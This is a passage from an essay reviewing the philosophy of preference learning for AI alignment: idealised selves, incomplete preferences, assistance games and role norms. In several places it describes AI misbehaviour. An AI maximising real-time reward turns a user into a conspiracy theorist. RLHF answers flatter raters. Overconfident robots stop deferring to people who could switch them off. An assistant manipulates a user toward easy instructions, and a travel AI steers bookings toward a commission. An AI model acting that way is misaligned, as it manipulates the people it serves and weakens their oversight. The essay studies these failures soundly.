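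Idealising could remove inconsistency by giving people information, which removes conflicts that rest on false beliefs. A student who values a mug more as a seller than as a chooser might settle on one figure after learning exactly how much they would enjoy owning it. Reflection could remove other conflicts. In a passage Horne quotes, the philosopher Michael Smith argues that people gain and lose basic desires mainly by asking whether their desires are systematically justifiable. Someone who can't fit two desires into any general account of what they care about may give one up.

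The idealised self requires only a fact about what the person would want after idealising, whereas preference purification requires an inner rational agent that already exists inside the person. But idealising may not make preferences coherent, since even SuperReasoner could take whichever dessert was more prominent. A theorist can require the idealised self to be coherent, but then has to explain how it becomes so.

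### Why improve desires at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) what could justify appealing to an idealised self. Someone who wants to know the time is wise to charge their watch and have it cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a well-kept watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and maintaining the watch wouldn't make it more accurate.

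Subjectivists hold that things are good for people because people want them. If value were independent of desire, well-informed desires might track it better, but subjectivists deny that it is. Enoch thinks this leaves them with two bad options. They can count every actual desire, which suits their theory but makes it good for someone who mistakes petrol for gin to drink the petrol. Or they can count idealised desires instead because the results look more plausible, but then they seem to be adjusting the theory to fit answers they already had.

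An AI designer faces the same question. A designer who thinks there are no values beyond what people want has to say what a simulated person's answer would be more accurate about after another thousand years of reflection, since greater accuracy is why the extra time seems natural to give.

Sobel replies that the idealised self would have a more accurate view of the options. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is. Sobel compares idealising to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean the taster's palate between flavours, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and the testers don't need a view about which one the taster ought to like. Similarly, what each option would be like is independent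 of the person's desires, but those desires still determine which option is good for them.

Enoch was not persuaded. His reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returns to the fact that philosophers with such theories usually count only some of a person's actual responses. He had already challenged philosophers who don't idealise at all on this point. Donald Hubin, for example, counts only what people actually want for its own sake, and Enoch asked why only those desires should count. In 2005 he made one exception, for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept of value. Sobel points out that many leading defenders of idealising propose this, so the exception covers much of what Enoch was attacking.

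Sobel gives a good reason to correct misinformation, but that reason doesn't justify everything idealising is supposed to do. People who make the Allais choices need not have any false beliefs to correct. With a better forecast, they might learn how much they would regret losing a guaranteed half-million and still choose the same way. Requiring the idealised self to be consistent would need a separate defence.

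A perfect forecast may also be impossible. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could compare all their possible first kisses from experience, because after one kiss the next can't be a first. An AI with unlimited computing power could give each kiss to a different copy of the person, but no copy would have experienced them all, and something would still have to combine their reports.

### Choosing how to idealise

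Even if some idealising is justified, someone has to choose the procedure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay "On the limits of idealized values", compares people with a robot whose program contains the instruction to maximise paperclips. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and better informed, checking after each change that the instruction had survived. They could read the robot's values from its program without idealising it. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such instruction. Their values are whatever the idealisation produces, so nobody can check the output against an original.

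This makes it hard to distinguish insight from corruption. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who hears about it might call it brainwashing. After reading it, the same person would say it had opened their eyes, whether it had given them insight or corrupted them.

Full information may also make the idealised self a stranger to the present one, because no human brain could hold it all. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that carry out some computation. This version can't explain the appeal except to say that it is a bit like happiness. The present Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which the imagined version calls a ridiculous mistake. The present Carlsmith can't tell whether his imagined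 self has discovered something precious or stopped being anything like him.

The facts alone don't seem to determine how to idealise a person. Full information is the best candidate because it leaves nothing to learn, but two idealised versions of a person could learn the same facts in different orders and end up with different values. Information also leaves many conflicts unresolved. If someone can't work out from what they know now how to weigh security against generosity, Carlsmith sees little reason to think they could if they knew everything. A designer could add rules for weighing intuitions against simple principles, or for how thousands of copies of the person should debate and vote. One suggestion is to borrow the standards of reasoning used in physics and mathematics, but those are justified by their success in finding the truth, and subjectivists don't think there is a truth of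 that kind about values.

The person could choose the procedure instead, but this leads to the same regress as letting them choose the method for Armstrong's synthesis. It also gives their meta-preferences an authority that needs defending. If someone wants a colleague to suffer and wishes they didn't want this, both are desires, and Carlsmith asks why the wish should automatically take priority. Some people would also choose badly. A person might pick a procedure that permanently fixed their present beliefs before they had learned anything, and no choice they made would count as a mistake.

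Objecting that they wouldn't choose that procedure if they were better informed is circular. It makes the right idealisation the one a person would choose after being idealised, so we need to know which idealisation to apply first. Requiring a procedure to approve of itself rules out very little, because anyone able to brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could also make them remember the brainwashing as an awakening. Extra checks don't help much either. If ten copies of the person spend a thousand years on every step of the reasoning, we still need a reason for using ten copies rather than a hundred.

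### Agreement among the candidates

Carlsmith allows that all sensible procedures may lead to much the same values. Even if they don't, they may agree on a great deal. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves would spend their resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. He might also do better to trust almost any of them than to act on his present views without further reflection.

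One reader of the essay proposed idealising in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next. The early steps might remove obvious problems, such as having to think while fending off a catastrophe. The reader conceded that after a few steps the hard questions about which idealisation is best come back, and that even the easy steps involve value judgements, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

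This resembles Armstrong's hope that every reasonable synthesis will be adequate, and it has a similar limit. Two selves may agree about bricks while one wants puppies and the other wants mirrored machines, and an AI that has to maximise something would still need to choose between them.

### Creating values by choosing

Carlsmith objects that the theory makes people passive, because they are forever trying to match a standard set by someone else, even if that someone is a hypothetical version of themselves. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have it. If you ask what you should do, the answer is whatever you would do in exactly this situation. But you were waiting for that answer before doing anything. More facts can't end this loop, since you already have them all, so you have to make a choice.

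Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values, and that they do so throughout the process of working them out, not only at the end. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it. What an idealised self would want is one more fact to consider, and people can treat such selves as advisers they don't have to obey.

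This is hard to reconcile with ambitious value learning, because some of the values the AI is supposed to learn would not exist until people chose them. An AI might be able to predict the choice, but Carlsmith would treat the prediction as advice too. He notes that people aren't indifferent between the options the way they are between two identical boxes of cereal, but admits he hasn't otherwise worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. Until someone explains the difference, it isn't clear how much the choice adds over a coin toss.

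### Too many ideal selves

Horne reaches a related conclusion with the example of Greenie, who wants health, happiness, good relationships and interesting work, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. With full information and perfect reasoning, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist and find purpose and close friendships in that life. Someone who believes in objective moral reasons can rule out the terrorist's life, but a subjectivist can't if it fits Greenie's desires well enough.

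One ideal Greenie might appreciate all these lives and find them equally good, in which case she gives no guidance on choosing between them. Or there may be several ideal Greenies, some of whom find the others repulsive. In either case, idealising does not produce a single answer.

A natural tie-breaker is to follow the ideal self most like the present Greenie. Horne objects that there are many ways to measure likeness, such as how many values the two share, how strong those values are or how long she has held them. Giving the present Greenie special weight is also odd, since the reason for idealising her was that she is often wrong.

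Horne also considers letting the ideal selves vote. The following invented example shows how much would depend on the voting method. Suppose nine ideal selves rank three careers:

| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Banker | Biologist | Conservationist |
| 3 | Biologist | Conservationist | Banker |
| 2 | Conservationist | Biologist | Banker |

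If only first choices count, the banker wins with four votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, the biologist wins with 12 points to the banker's 8 and the conservationist's 7. Five of the nine selves would prefer either of the other careers to banking. Someone must also decide how many selves there are, because splitting the biologist into one who studies whales and one who studies coral could change the result.

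Horne suspects that social choice theory could supply a suitable method, but objects that the verdict might not move the real Greenie. Subjectivism was attractive because it tied people's reasons to what moves them, whereas this verdict would come from a complicated count among selves who may support it for incompatible reasons.

Horne therefore proposes that the actual self choose which ideal self to trust, much as a voter chooses a representative who will then use their own judgement. This leaves the choice to the badly informed person whom idealising was supposed to improve, but Horne answers that Greenie can't choose an irrational ideal self, because every candidate is already fully informed and coherent. If she follows the biologist for a while and then changes her mind, her ideal selves will have changed too, because they now start from someone who has spent years on marine biology.

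The proposal gives a unique answer only if there is a definite fact about which self Greenie would choose, and Horne accepts that the problem would remain without one. Nobody can survey all their ideal selves, so an AI would have to predict which one they would choose. If Greenie would pick the biologist after meeting her first and the banker after meeting him first, the AI would face the same instability as before. Joe's choice of dessert depended on the display, and a choice between whole lives is probably at least as sensitive to presentation.

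### When the AI can change the person

Later selves raise a further difficulty because an AI can help bring them about. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant has to choose between following her earlier instructions and her later ones. It might also learn that she is easier to satisfy if it soothes her worries about her health.

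Most alignment methods use one fixed reward function. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that someone in state θ assigns when action a takes the world from s to s′. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

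Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to normal. Ordinary Bob values being shown them at −100, and conspiracy-theorist Bob values it at 100. To keep the sums simple, suppose both value the AI doing nothing at 0.

Over three steps of constant exposure, the ordinary Bob would score the AI's behaviour at −300, and Bob the conspiracy theorist would score it at 300. If Bob scores each step as he sees it at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Leaving him alone would score 0, so an AI that maximises this total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

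Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. The table applies each to a Bob who starts out ordinary.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Converts him | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Nothing | Can lock in early views |
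| Natural shifts reward | Bob's at each step, as it would have been without the AI | Nothing | Gives up on helping him develop better views than he otherwise would |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the AI must not alter how his views develop | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Nothing | Can favour clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
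| Privileged reward | That of one version of Bob, chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version's, and none may do worse than under inaction | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Several of these correspond roughly to existing methods. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward. The usual form of RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so flattery in the answer can sway them. Coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward, and Armstrong's U_H, which he builds from the person at a single moment, is effectively one too.

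Using Bob's initial reward seems safe only if the AI meets him before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one, the AI will keep him that way, and will convert him again if he recovers by chance. Using the initial reward also doesn't remove the incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. An AI that follows his initial wishes will encourage him until he becomes one, then keep him writing even though he now hates it (a reward of −10 per step).

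Real-time reward has a more general problem. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about if the person's long-run average reward after it can exceed the best they could get without it. This condition depends only on how satisfied the person ends up, so it applies equally to a good education and to Bob's conversion.

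ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow beneficial influence. The AI may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the result of inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. A tutor could pass if the pupil would welcome the lessons both before and after learning, but in Bob's case only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

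A single utility function might avoid this problem by taking Bob's state into account, as it can with regret or mood. Carroll and colleagues reply that such a function either amounts to real-time reward or leaves open whose evaluation applies in each state.

Their examples are deliberately tiny, so they prove that each notion can fail but not how often. In the model, a person's reward function is whatever the best available learning method would infer at that moment, so losing interest in breakfast after eating it could count as a change of reward function. Better methods might remove such cases, but they would be less likely to remove Bob's, since he disagrees with his other self about the same action. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

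### Governing how preferences change

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI systems will shape people's preferences whatever their designers intend, so that influence is the main thing to govern. An aligned AI would influence how preferences develop in ways that are acceptable, which makes alignment a problem of control over time. The paper divides preferences into layers (passing wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values) that can conflict and change at different speeds.

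The paper also reviews psychological research showing that people tend to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, especially if their preference was weak or uncertain to begin with. An AI that fills gaps in someone's preferences by asking them to choose may therefore create the preferences it records. The paper also points out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want, so a ban on all influence would prohibit much that people approve of.

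Under the proposed standard, preferences should develop through a process that is coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation, empowering, and endorsed by people on reflection. Unlike the eight notions, this standard can distinguish a lesson from a deception even when both leave people equally satisfied. The evidence requirement alone would presumably rule out Bob's conversion.

The requirement of endorsement is less helpful, because the converted Bob endorses his conversion. Relying on the ordinary Bob's endorsement has the same problem as initial reward, and relying on an idealised Bob's requires someone to choose the idealisation. Harder cases than Bob's may involve no falsehoods. An AI could give someone accurate information about religious music and competitive sport, and the person they become might depend on which it mentioned first.

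### What more data could settle

Data about a person can settle some of these disputes by showing that the glass contains petrol, that someone would love kiwi fruit, or that an AI changed Bob's mind with forgeries. With enough computing power, an AI could also test Carlsmith's hope of convergence by running many idealisations of the same person and comparing the results, though nobody has done this for anything like a whole person. If the idealised versions all wanted the same things, the choice of procedure would hardly matter, although Carlsmith would still allow the person to refuse.

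Suppose instead that 90 out of 100 idealised Greenies become biologists and 10 become terrorists. The 90% figure depends on which procedures the AI tried. Someone who included more procedures that expose her to radical politics might get 60%. To treat the figure as evidence of what Greenie really values, one has to decide which procedures are reasonable and how much each should count, and one can't settle that by doing more runs.

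Carroll and colleagues suppose that the AI knows everything it could learn about Bob, including each reward function he might have and how every action would change him. This still doesn't settle which reward function the AI should follow, because Bob before the change and Bob after it disagree, and the data describe both accurately. They also note that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. For example, the same numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise until a few weeks of it make them love it. Many people would want an AI to override that person's reluctance but respect Bob's. Because the mathematics is the same in both cases, the difference has to come from a judgement about which kinds of change are legitimate.

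The AI could ask the person to make that judgement. Their answer would be useful evidence of what they think today, but the ordinary Bob and the converted Bob would answer differently. An AI that follows whichever Bob it asks has already given the present self authority.

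## Leaving some options unranked, or giving up preferences as the target

An AI that maximises a utility function has to choose between the two Bobs, and between a seller's valuation of a mug and a chooser's. An AI could avoid many such decisions by ranking one option above another only when a person's choices clearly favour it, and leaving other pairs unranked. That means giving up completeness, the axiom that a person either prefers one of two options or finds them equally good. Some researchers go further and argue that AI shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all.

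### Ranking what a person never reverses

The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a ranking of this kind in *Beyond revealed preference* (2009). Roughly, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the context. Bernheim explains that this defines welfare directly by choice, so economists don't have to assume that true preferences lie behind the choices.

Someone with the median valuations values the mug at $3.12 when they don't own it and $7.12 when they do. They always choose the mug over $2 and $9 over the mug, but they prefer $5 to the mug only when they don't own it. The mug therefore ranks above $2 and below $9, and the mug and $5 are unranked relative to each other.

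Bernheim and Rangel show that under weak assumptions the ranking has no cycles. Suppose it put x above y, y above z, and z above x. If a person were offered all three, x would rule out choosing y, y would rule out choosing z, and z would rule out choosing x. But they have to choose something, so the cycle is impossible as long as the evidence includes a choice from all three.

The ranking also covers as many pairs as possible without overruling anyone's choices, so it preserves people's mistakes. If a customer always picks the more expensive of two electricity tariffs because the cheaper one is too complicated to understand, the ranking puts the more expensive one on top.

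Someone still has to decide which contexts count. Suppose the person once took $2 instead of the mug because they were running for a train. If that choice counts, the mug no longer ranks above $2. If the economist excludes choices made by sellers, $5 ranks above the mug. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that theories of preference cannot determine which conditions to set aside, so economists have to bring in judgements about human flourishing from outside those theories.

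Including more contexts can only remove rankings, and one mistaken choice is enough to remove a ranking. The raters who reversed about a third of their chatbot comparisons after three days would leave about a third of the pairs unranked, and asking them again could only increase that number. Bernheim and Rangel concede that their criterion doesn't settle every comparison but say that economists can refine it in principled ways. A refinement that discards some choices, however, again requires deciding which ones are mistakes.

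### Several utility functions instead of one

A set of utility functions can also represent gaps. One option ranks above another only if every function in the set gives it the higher number. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a holiday in either Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose a traveller thinks it would be reasonable to give value for money 60% of the weight and architecture 40%, and just as reasonable to do the reverse. With some invented scores, the two functions give these totals:

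| Option | Value for money | Architecture | Total with money at 60% | Total with money at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lisbon | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Barcelona | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Lisbon, small discount | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Lisbon, large discount | 11 | 4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |

The two functions order Lisbon and Barcelona differently, so the cities are unranked. They aren't tied, because if they were, the small discount on Lisbon would settle the choice. It raises Lisbon's score on both functions, but the second still ranks Barcelona higher. Philosophers call this the small improvement test. Only the large discount settles the choice. An AI that averaged the two functions would give each city 6.0, treat them as tied, and book Lisbon to save one cent.

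The range of weights matters as much as the range of contexts did for the mug. If the traveller also considered it reasonable to give money only 30% of the weight, Lisbon with the large discount would score 6.1 to Barcelona's 6.8 under that weighting, and the pair would be unranked again. Allowing every possible weighting would be absurd. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would then be unranked, because some weighting puts all the weight on cake. Somebody has to decide which weightings are reasonable, and it is hard to see why the limit should be 40% and not 39%.

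Bernheim and Rangel's ranking doesn't always correspond to a set of functions. Someone might never choose coffee when tea is available, and never choose water when coffee is available, but sometimes choose water over tea when there is no coffee. The resulting ranking has no cycle, but any function that ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water also ranks tea above water, so no set of such functions can leave tea and water unranked. A designer who wants a set of functions has to override some of this person's choices.

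### Forced choices and the robot that defers

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that AI systems will stay under human supervision only if they allow for gaps in people's preferences. The argument uses an assistance game, a mathematical model in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn this utility from the person's choices. After seeing some choices, the robot thinks of a new action. It can carry out the action, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows the action or switches the robot off.

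If the person has a single utility function, the results are as follows.

| Person | Robot | Is deferring the best option? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never errs | Certain of the person's utilities | It equals the best alternative |
| Never errs | Uncertain | Yes |
| Sometimes errs | Certain | No |
| Sometimes errs | Uncertain | It depends on the case |

Suppose the robot thinks its action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. If the person never errs, deferring to them is worth 5, because they block the action when it would do harm. If they make the wrong decision a fifth of the time, deferring is still worth 3. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, deferring to a person who errs that often is worth only 8, so the robot does better by acting. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used a single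 best estimate of the person's utilities and ignored its uncertainty never deferred.

Gaps become a problem when the robot's data come from forced choices. The paper considers a fully rational person with two utility functions who has to choose between two options that the functions rank differently. She gives each function a weight, and the weights vary slightly from one occasion to the next. Suppose the traveller gives the first function in the table a weight that averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks Lisbon whenever that weight is above 0.5, which is about 84% of the time. A robot that assumes she has one utility function will mistake the other 16% of her choices for errors. If it is also certain what that function is, it will stop deferring to her.

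The paper proposes letting people answer that neither option is better and having the robot learn several utility functions. It then states that deferring to a rational person is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better according to every function.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single function, because it allows the robot to defer but doesn't require it to. Suppose the traveller has a booking for Lisbon and the robot is considering switching her to Barcelona. The model assumes that people keep what they have unless the alternative is better, so if the robot defers, she keeps Lisbon. But switching her without asking isn't dominated either, since Barcelona is better by one of her functions.

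An uncertain robot that compares averages may have a reason not to defer. Suppose a change is equally likely to gain 10 by the first function and lose 1 by the second, or to lose 1 by the first and gain 10 by the second. A rational person would refuse it in either case, so deferring to her gains nothing, while going ahead gains 4.5 on average by each function. The guarantee can therefore fail for the average over the pairs of utilities she might have, even though it holds for each pair.

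The word "requires" in the title is also too strong for what the model shows about gaps. According to the last row of the table, a robot that is unsure of someone's utilities may still defer to them even if forced choices make them look error-prone. The argument against forced choices is strongest when the robot is also overconfident.

### What choices leave hidden

Wang raises a more general problem with learning values from behaviour. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily without having a preference, or may have formed a preference only by thinking it over. The booking is the same in all three cases. Wang doubts that adding an "incomparable" button to surveys would help much, because people would have to distinguish incomparability from uncertainty and from finding the options equal. Most people haven't learned to do this, and a panel of trained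 experts wouldn't represent everyone else.

Richer data can help in simple cases. In a simulation for the paper on assistance games, an artificial person could select both options when neither was better. From 100 choices, an algorithm learned two utility functions that reproduced the person's choices. But the researchers had given the algorithm the number of functions and the rule the person used to choose, which no one could do for a real person.

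An AI could instead run the small improvement test by offering discounts, which doesn't require the person to understand incomparability. But someone with a single utility function can pass the test too. Suppose Lisbon is worth 5 to them and Barcelona 5.5, but they can't perceive differences smaller than 1. If a discount raises Lisbon to 6.2, they notice that it is better than Lisbon at the old price, but not that it is better than Barcelona. They report no preference between the cities before or after the discount, just as someone with two functions would. An AI should help this person see that discounted Lisbon is better, whereas for someone with two functions there is no fact about which city is better.

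Most philosophers who work on such cases think some people lack a complete ranking of their options. Wang uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how unhappy his mother would be, he might still have no preference. A minority think hard choices always come from ignorance. If they are right, the student has a complete ranking that he can't discover, and a sufficiently capable AI might discover it for him.

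### What to do when nothing ranks higher

An AI that leaves two options unranked still has to act, so it needs some other way to decide what to do. It could defer to a person, keep whatever is already in place, or pick one of the options.

Organ allocation shows how deferring can work. Sharing donated livers over longer distances lets sicker patients receive them wherever they live, but increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of allocation policies, discarded those that were worse than another policy in some respect and better in none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Deferring suits a decision that a committee can take over several months, but a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and probably dangerous.

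Deferring also requires someone to decide whom to ask and when. The mug's owner would refuse $5 for it now, but would have taken $5 instead of the mug before owning it. Asking the question can also create a preference.

Keeping the default avoids these questions but favours the status quo. If the existing rule gives livers to nearby patients first, those patients keep their advantage only because that rule came first. Whoever sets the default for a new system has the same influence, but no earlier rule to justify the choice.

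Picking at random is quick and easy, and Wang thinks it would be entirely appropriate for the holiday. It would seem wrong for Sartre's student, although his options are unranked in the same formal sense, so the AI also needs a way to tell which choices are too serious to leave to chance. If the AI may pick in some other way, its owner could make it follow the owner's preferences wherever the user has none. A travel company's AI could always book the city that pays the company a commission without ever going against the traveller's preferences.

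Wang also considers letting the AI resolve the choice as the student might, by reflecting on its objectives and revising them until it prefers one option. No existing system can do this the way people do, and letting an AI alter its own values is risky. Wang suggests that people may want to make some of these trade-offs themselves even if an AI could.

### Can an agent with gaps be exploited?

A traditional argument for completeness is that anyone with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent holds the Lisbon holiday with the small discount. A trader offers to swap it for Barcelona, and the agent may agree because the two are unranked. The trader then offers to swap Barcelona for Lisbon at full price. These are also unranked, so the agent may agree again. It now has Lisbon without the discount, which is worse by both functions than what it started with.

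*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports a reply from philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen that an agent can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up discounted Lisbon for Barcelona, it would refuse to switch to Lisbon at full price, and it doesn't need to rank the two cities to do this.

This protection makes the agent's choices depend on its past. Another agent with the same preferences could accept Lisbon at full price if it had started with Barcelona. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends completeness with a money pump, rules out this dependence by relying on the principle that only the options still open are relevant to a choice. Most people would probably find it sensible to remember what they have given up. But an AI that acts for someone over many years would need to know which of the person's refusals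 still count, including those made before the AI arrived.

An agent that swaps only when every function ranks the new option higher is also safe, because each swap leaves it better off by every function. But it will miss some gains. Suppose one change gains 10 by the first function and loses 1 by the second, and another change does the reverse. Together they gain 9 by both functions, but the agent will refuse each change if it considers them one at a time.

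Incomplete preferences therefore don't necessarily make a person exploitable, and an AI can't justify filling the gaps in someone's preferences as protection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests deliberately building such gaps into AI systems. An assistant that gets a higher reward from easy instructions has a reason to persuade its user to give them. It loses that reason if it ranks two outcomes only when both follow the same sequence of instructions. The idea extends Thornley's work on AI systems that don't resist being switched off, and the paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences at scale.

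### Norms for a role

The same paper's main proposal is to stop treating preferences as the target. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about values, but satisfying them isn't the goal. Each AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate those norms.

The paper still accepts reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, such as buying groceries and planning travel, although Wang's two cities suggest that someone may have no preference even when choosing a holiday. It also argues that chatbot developers already follow norms more than they admit. When raters judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, they are applying a standard for what a chatbot should do, and their judgements needn't match what they would want for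 themselves.

The proposed standard for a general-purpose AI is that of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what someone wants and recognises that some choices are hard. It would tell the traveller about prices and buildings, then leave the decision to them. It lets people's values develop without manipulating them, so it wouldn't convert Bob to conspiracy theories to get a higher score. It may also refuse to help one person harm another.

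Negotiated norms can also protect people a vote would ignore. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would favour building it, but a fair agreement might give copyright holders a veto. The paper argues that people can agree on rules like this far more easily than on a single ranking of all outcomes, which is plausible for many everyday uses of AI.

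If people don't reach an agreement, the paper would allow an AI to follow norms they would hypothetically agree on. Someone then has to decide how well informed the imagined negotiators are and what happens if they fail to agree. A designer constructing a person's idealised self faces much the same choices.

The proposal gives up much of what ambitious value learning was meant to achieve. Norms for assistants govern how an AI treats its user, but they don't rank futures that nobody has imagined. The paper presents this as an advantage because it rejects the goal of having a single powerful AI optimise the world on everyone's behalf.

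### When the norms conflict

Wang objects that norms for a role can conflict without a common scale, just as a person's values can. Everyone might agree that a system for allocating livers should help the sickest patients and avoid wasting organs. They could still have no view on how much extra risk of waste is worth accepting to reach a sicker patient further away. Replacing preferences with norms therefore doesn't determine how to trade one goal off against the other.

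The objection is less damaging to a good assistant, whose norms require it to hand hard choices back to the user, because norms can settle who should decide even when they don't settle the choice itself. But this helps only if someone is available and has time to decide. A self-driving car's norms about safety and progress conflict constantly, and it has to act without waiting for a person to resolve the conflict.

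Thick models of value might resolve some of these conflicts. Edelman and colleagues use the term for structured descriptions of values that include the reasons behind them and how they relate to each other. A preference ordering treats an addiction and a love of one's children alike, as things a person chooses. A thick model sets conditions on what can count as a value, such as being part of living well and not just a means to something else. If honesty and tact conflict, a broader value, such as respect for the person one is talking to, may explain when each should take priority. But such a value may not exist for every conflict. Sartre's student may have fully understood his reasons and still had no broader value that could decide between them.

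Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues tried a version of this approach with a representative sample of Americans. In one case, they asked how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when deciding. Some first gave answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" but ended by describing the chance to consult a trusted mentor. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph to find which values ranked highest. Afterwards, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value had not ranked highest.

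That figure is encouraging for a divisive subject, but it measures whether people accept the process, not whether the graph captures their values. The interviewer may also have changed what people thought while helping them say it. And the researchers decided beforehand what counted as a value, excluding slogans and anything merely instrumental. Edelman and colleagues criticise economists for using such judgements to decide which choices to ignore. They make similar judgements themselves, though they do so openly and let people fill in the content. They describe the field as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

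Wang thinks developers should keep using preferences, partly because data about behaviour are plentiful. The alternatives also tend to rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic. A shopper can express a preference without knowing what an instrumental value is, but a designer of thick models has to decide which of the shopper's reasons qualify. A preferentist could add that people's judgements about norms are also preferences, about rules instead of outcomes, and may depend just as much on the wording of the question.

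Wang would rather make the AI's representation of preferences less precise. The AI would contain several reward models, each with slightly different weights, and would count an option as better only if all of them agreed. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members disagree. Wang hasn't tested the proposal, and a designer would still have to choose which reward models to include.
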